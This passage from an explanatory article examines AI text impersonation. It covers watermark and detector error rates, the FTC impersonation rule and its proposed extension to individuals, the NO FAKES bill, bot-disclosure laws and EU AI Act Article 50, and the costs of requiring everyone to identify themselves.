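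If watermarked text is 75% green and human text is 50% green by chance, a 200-word text would contain on average 150 green words if the program wrote it and 100 if a person did. Flagging every text with at least 125 would catch nearly all of the program's texts and fewer than one human text in 3,000. With ten-word messages, flagging those with at least eight green words would catch only 53% of the program's messages, along with 5.5% of the human ones. An operator can also avoid the watermark by downloading a model that has none.

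### Ninety right alarms and 4,995 wrong ones

When few of a platform's messages are impersonations, a detector with a 5% false positive rate can be wrong about most of the messages it flags. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 messages are impersonations, and that the detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 90 messages correctly and 4,995 wrongly (5% of 99,900), so fewer than 2% of its flags would be right.

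| Version of the example | Impersonations flagged | Other messages flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector above | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| A detector that wrongly flags only 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| The detector above, and the login must also be unusual | 72 | 100 | 42% |
| The detector above, but people let a chatbot draft a tenth of the other messages | 90 | 13,487 | 0.7% |

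The third row assumes that 80% of impersonations but only 2% of other messages come from an unusual login, regardless of wording. Combining two mediocre signals then helps almost as much as building a detector with one-fiftieth as many false alarms. But it misses 18 of the 90 impersonations otherwise caught, which would include every bot that runs on the target's own computer.

The last row assumes that the detector looks for machine-written text and recognises 90% of the drafts. It correctly flags those drafts as machine-written, but that doesn't show that an impostor sent them. Such a detector becomes less useful for finding impostors as more people use chatbots to write.

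A platform that blocked every flagged message in the original example would block about 55 honest messages for each impersonation. It could show a warning instead, but people soon stop reading a warning that is wrong 98% of the time. The errors may also affect some groups more than others. *When Detection Fails* cites a study whose title states that such detectors are biased against non-native English speakers.

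A flag that a message may come from an impersonator is more useful as a reason for a quick second check than as proof. An app could tell the recipient, "You've never had a message from this device before. Want to call her?" This does no harm if the sender is genuine, provided that it doesn't appear every day.

### Fraud: the FTC's rule and its missing clause

The main American and European rules on AI impersonation cover fraud, the use of a person's voice or face, and the failure to disclose that a program is being used. None of them forbids imitating someone's writing style in itself.

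The FTC's *Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses*, in force since 2024, bans falsely posing as a government body or a business, or as one of their officials, employees or agents, if this is likely to affect someone's decisions about goods or services. The ban covers any method of impersonation, including text alone. It can apply to a chatbot that poses as someone's bank manager, but it doesn't cover impersonating a person in a private role, such as a sister.

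In a notice in the Federal Register (2024), the FTC proposed closing this gap with a ban on impersonating individuals. The proposal would also make companies liable for supplying goods or services that they knew, or had reason to know, impostors would use. State attorneys general had told the FTC about thousands of complaints a year that fit neither category, such as those about romance scams and people posing as grandchildren. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, had received reports of more than $500 million in losses to romance scams in 2021. The Electronic Privacy Information Center argued that the true losses were probably higher, because victims are less likely to report something so personal.

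The agency held a hearing in January 2025, according to the timeline in Truth in Advertising's *FTC Impersonation Scams Rule Comments*, but it hasn't adopted the ban. In June 2026, eCFR's *Title 16* (2026), the government's continuously updated text of the regulations, still showed the rule with its old title and original three sections. The FTC's *Regulatory Agenda* (2026) listed the rule among current rulemakings in August. In September, the FTC asked for public comment on the role of platforms. According to Newsroom America's *FTC Seeks Public Comment on Updating Impersonation Rule* (2026), the agency wants to know whether the way platforms optimise advertising spreads impersonation scams.

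Someone who poses as your sister to take your money commits fraud under general criminal law, even without the clause missing from the FTC's rule. The clause would add another way to get the money back. Newsroom America reports that the FTC has won more than $80 million in redress for consumers since the existing rule took effect.

Since 2011, California's penal code has made it a crime to impersonate a real person online, credibly and without consent, in order to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud someone. The law covers text, whether a person or a chatbot writes it. It requires a harmful purpose, so impersonating your brother as a practical joke is legal.

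### Likeness: the NO FAKES bill

The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would give everyone a property right in their voice and visual likeness, and let them sue over an unauthorised "digital replica". The bill defines this as a highly realistic, computer-generated representation of someone's voice or visual likeness in a recording, image, audiovisual work or transmission. A text message in someone's style contains neither a voice nor a face, so the bill wouldn't cover most of the bots described so far, though it could cover one that also sent voice notes.

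Even Jennifer Crecente's family would probably not have benefited from this right. The chatbot used a real yearbook photo, not a computer-generated one, and the right normally ends ten years after a person's death unless someone is still making authorised public use of the likeness.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill in June. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, blocked it on 30 September. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

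Existing state law sometimes reaches further. *Is This Real?* (2026), an overview by the law firm Wiley, explains that the right of publicity protects people against unauthorised commercial use of their name, likeness, voice or other identifying attributes. A company that sold a text-only chatbot under a singer's name would be using the name, but it is much less certain that a writing style alone could count as an "identifying attribute". The more ordinary the style, the weaker the claim would be. The right also concerns commercial use, so it offers little to someone whose former boyfriend runs a bot that imitates them for his own amusement.

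### Disclosure: state bot laws and Article 50

American states have also passed laws that require bots to be disclosed. California's law, as enacted in 2018, bans using a bot to mislead people in the state about whether it is human in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Disclosing the bot is enough to comply. The law defines a bot as an account whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person". An account where a person writes half the messages and a chatbot plugin writes the rest would probably fall outside this definition, even if the person were using it to sell something.

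Other state laws apply to businesses. Utah requires a company that uses generative AI to interact with consumers to disclose this when a consumer clearly asks. A 2025 California law requires operators of companion chatbots to notify users that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable user would otherwise believe it was. Laws like these address the kind of answer that Phillips collected, but not whom the chatbot is imitating.

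The European Union has the broadest duty of disclosure. Article 50 of its AI Act requires providers to design AI systems so that people who interact directly with them learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm COBALT, notes that the amendments postponing other parts of the Act did not change this date. According to FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, a breach can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

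Article 50 also requires providers to mark machine-generated content, including text, in a form that software can detect. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to FEDIL's *AI Act update*. Such a mark in a ten-word message has the same weakness as any short watermark, and it goes unnoticed if the recipient's app doesn't check for it.

The Act places fewer duties on the people who use these systems. It defines a deepfake as an image, audio or video, so its rule on labelling deepfakes doesn't cover imitated writing. Users must disclose machine-written text only if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest, and they are exempt if a human has reviewed it and takes editorial responsibility. Someone who lets a program answer friends has no duties as a user under the Act, because it excludes "personal non-professional activity".

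The provider must still ensure that people are told when they are interacting with an AI. That arguably includes your friend if ChatGPT sends them a reply its user hasn't read. If the user reads the draft and presses send, ChatGPT is interacting only with the user, so the duty doesn't extend to your friend. Article 50 also doesn't stop a bot that identifies itself as an AI from writing exactly like you.

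### The case against making everyone identify themselves

If platforms verified every account and labelled every machine-written sentence, some impersonation bots would disappear. So would a good deal that is worth keeping.

People have reasons to write under untraceable names. A woman who has left a violent husband may want advice from strangers without telling a platform where she lives, and an employee may want to describe what the company is dumping in the river. A rule that collects such people's passports to protect them from impostors exposes them to anyone who obtains the passports. Defenders of identification can reply that a proof of personhood needn't reveal a name, and that a label on a program identifies no human. These are good arguments for anonymous checks, but they don't justify identifying everyone, and an anonymous check can't establish that the writer is your friend.

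Parody is harder to separate from deception. The "ebooks" accounts copied real people's words with a Markov chain, and their readers knew they were jokes. The NO FAKES bill exempts satire, parody, news and documentaries, subject to conditions, and includes a way to contest mistaken removals. Some senators still weren't satisfied, and Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) quotes Mike Lee's worry that the bill could "inadvertently chill free speech". NetChoice, an industry group, argues that platforms would remove lawful content to avoid the bill's penalties, which for them run as high as $750,000 per work.

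Chris Coons, the bill's main sponsor, replies that people should decide how others use their voice and likeness, and calls the text a "real compromise". TikTok and YouTube support the bill, so the industry doesn't agree on the danger. The objection would be stronger if Congress extended the bill to writing. A computer-generated face can be recognisably Scarlett Johansson's, but thousands of people write "sorry, mad week!!", so a platform required to remove imitations of one of them couldn't tell which messages to remove.

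When the target has consented, the problem is deciding which messages need a label. Someone who can't type easily may rely on a program to turn a few words into a full reply. Whitney asks ChatGPT to soften her texts, and most people accept spelling corrections without thinking about it. Article 50 exempts programs that help with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user wrote, but nobody can say exactly how much softening is substantial. If every message written with such help carried a label, most messages would soon have one, and recipients would learn nothing from it.

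Supporters of labels can rightly answer that a friend's consent isn't the recipient's. That justifies telling recipients when nobody has read a message before it goes out, but it doesn't justify verifying anyone's identity. If your friend switched the program on herself, a passport check would only confirm that the account is hers. She could, though, send her friends one text to tell them about the program.
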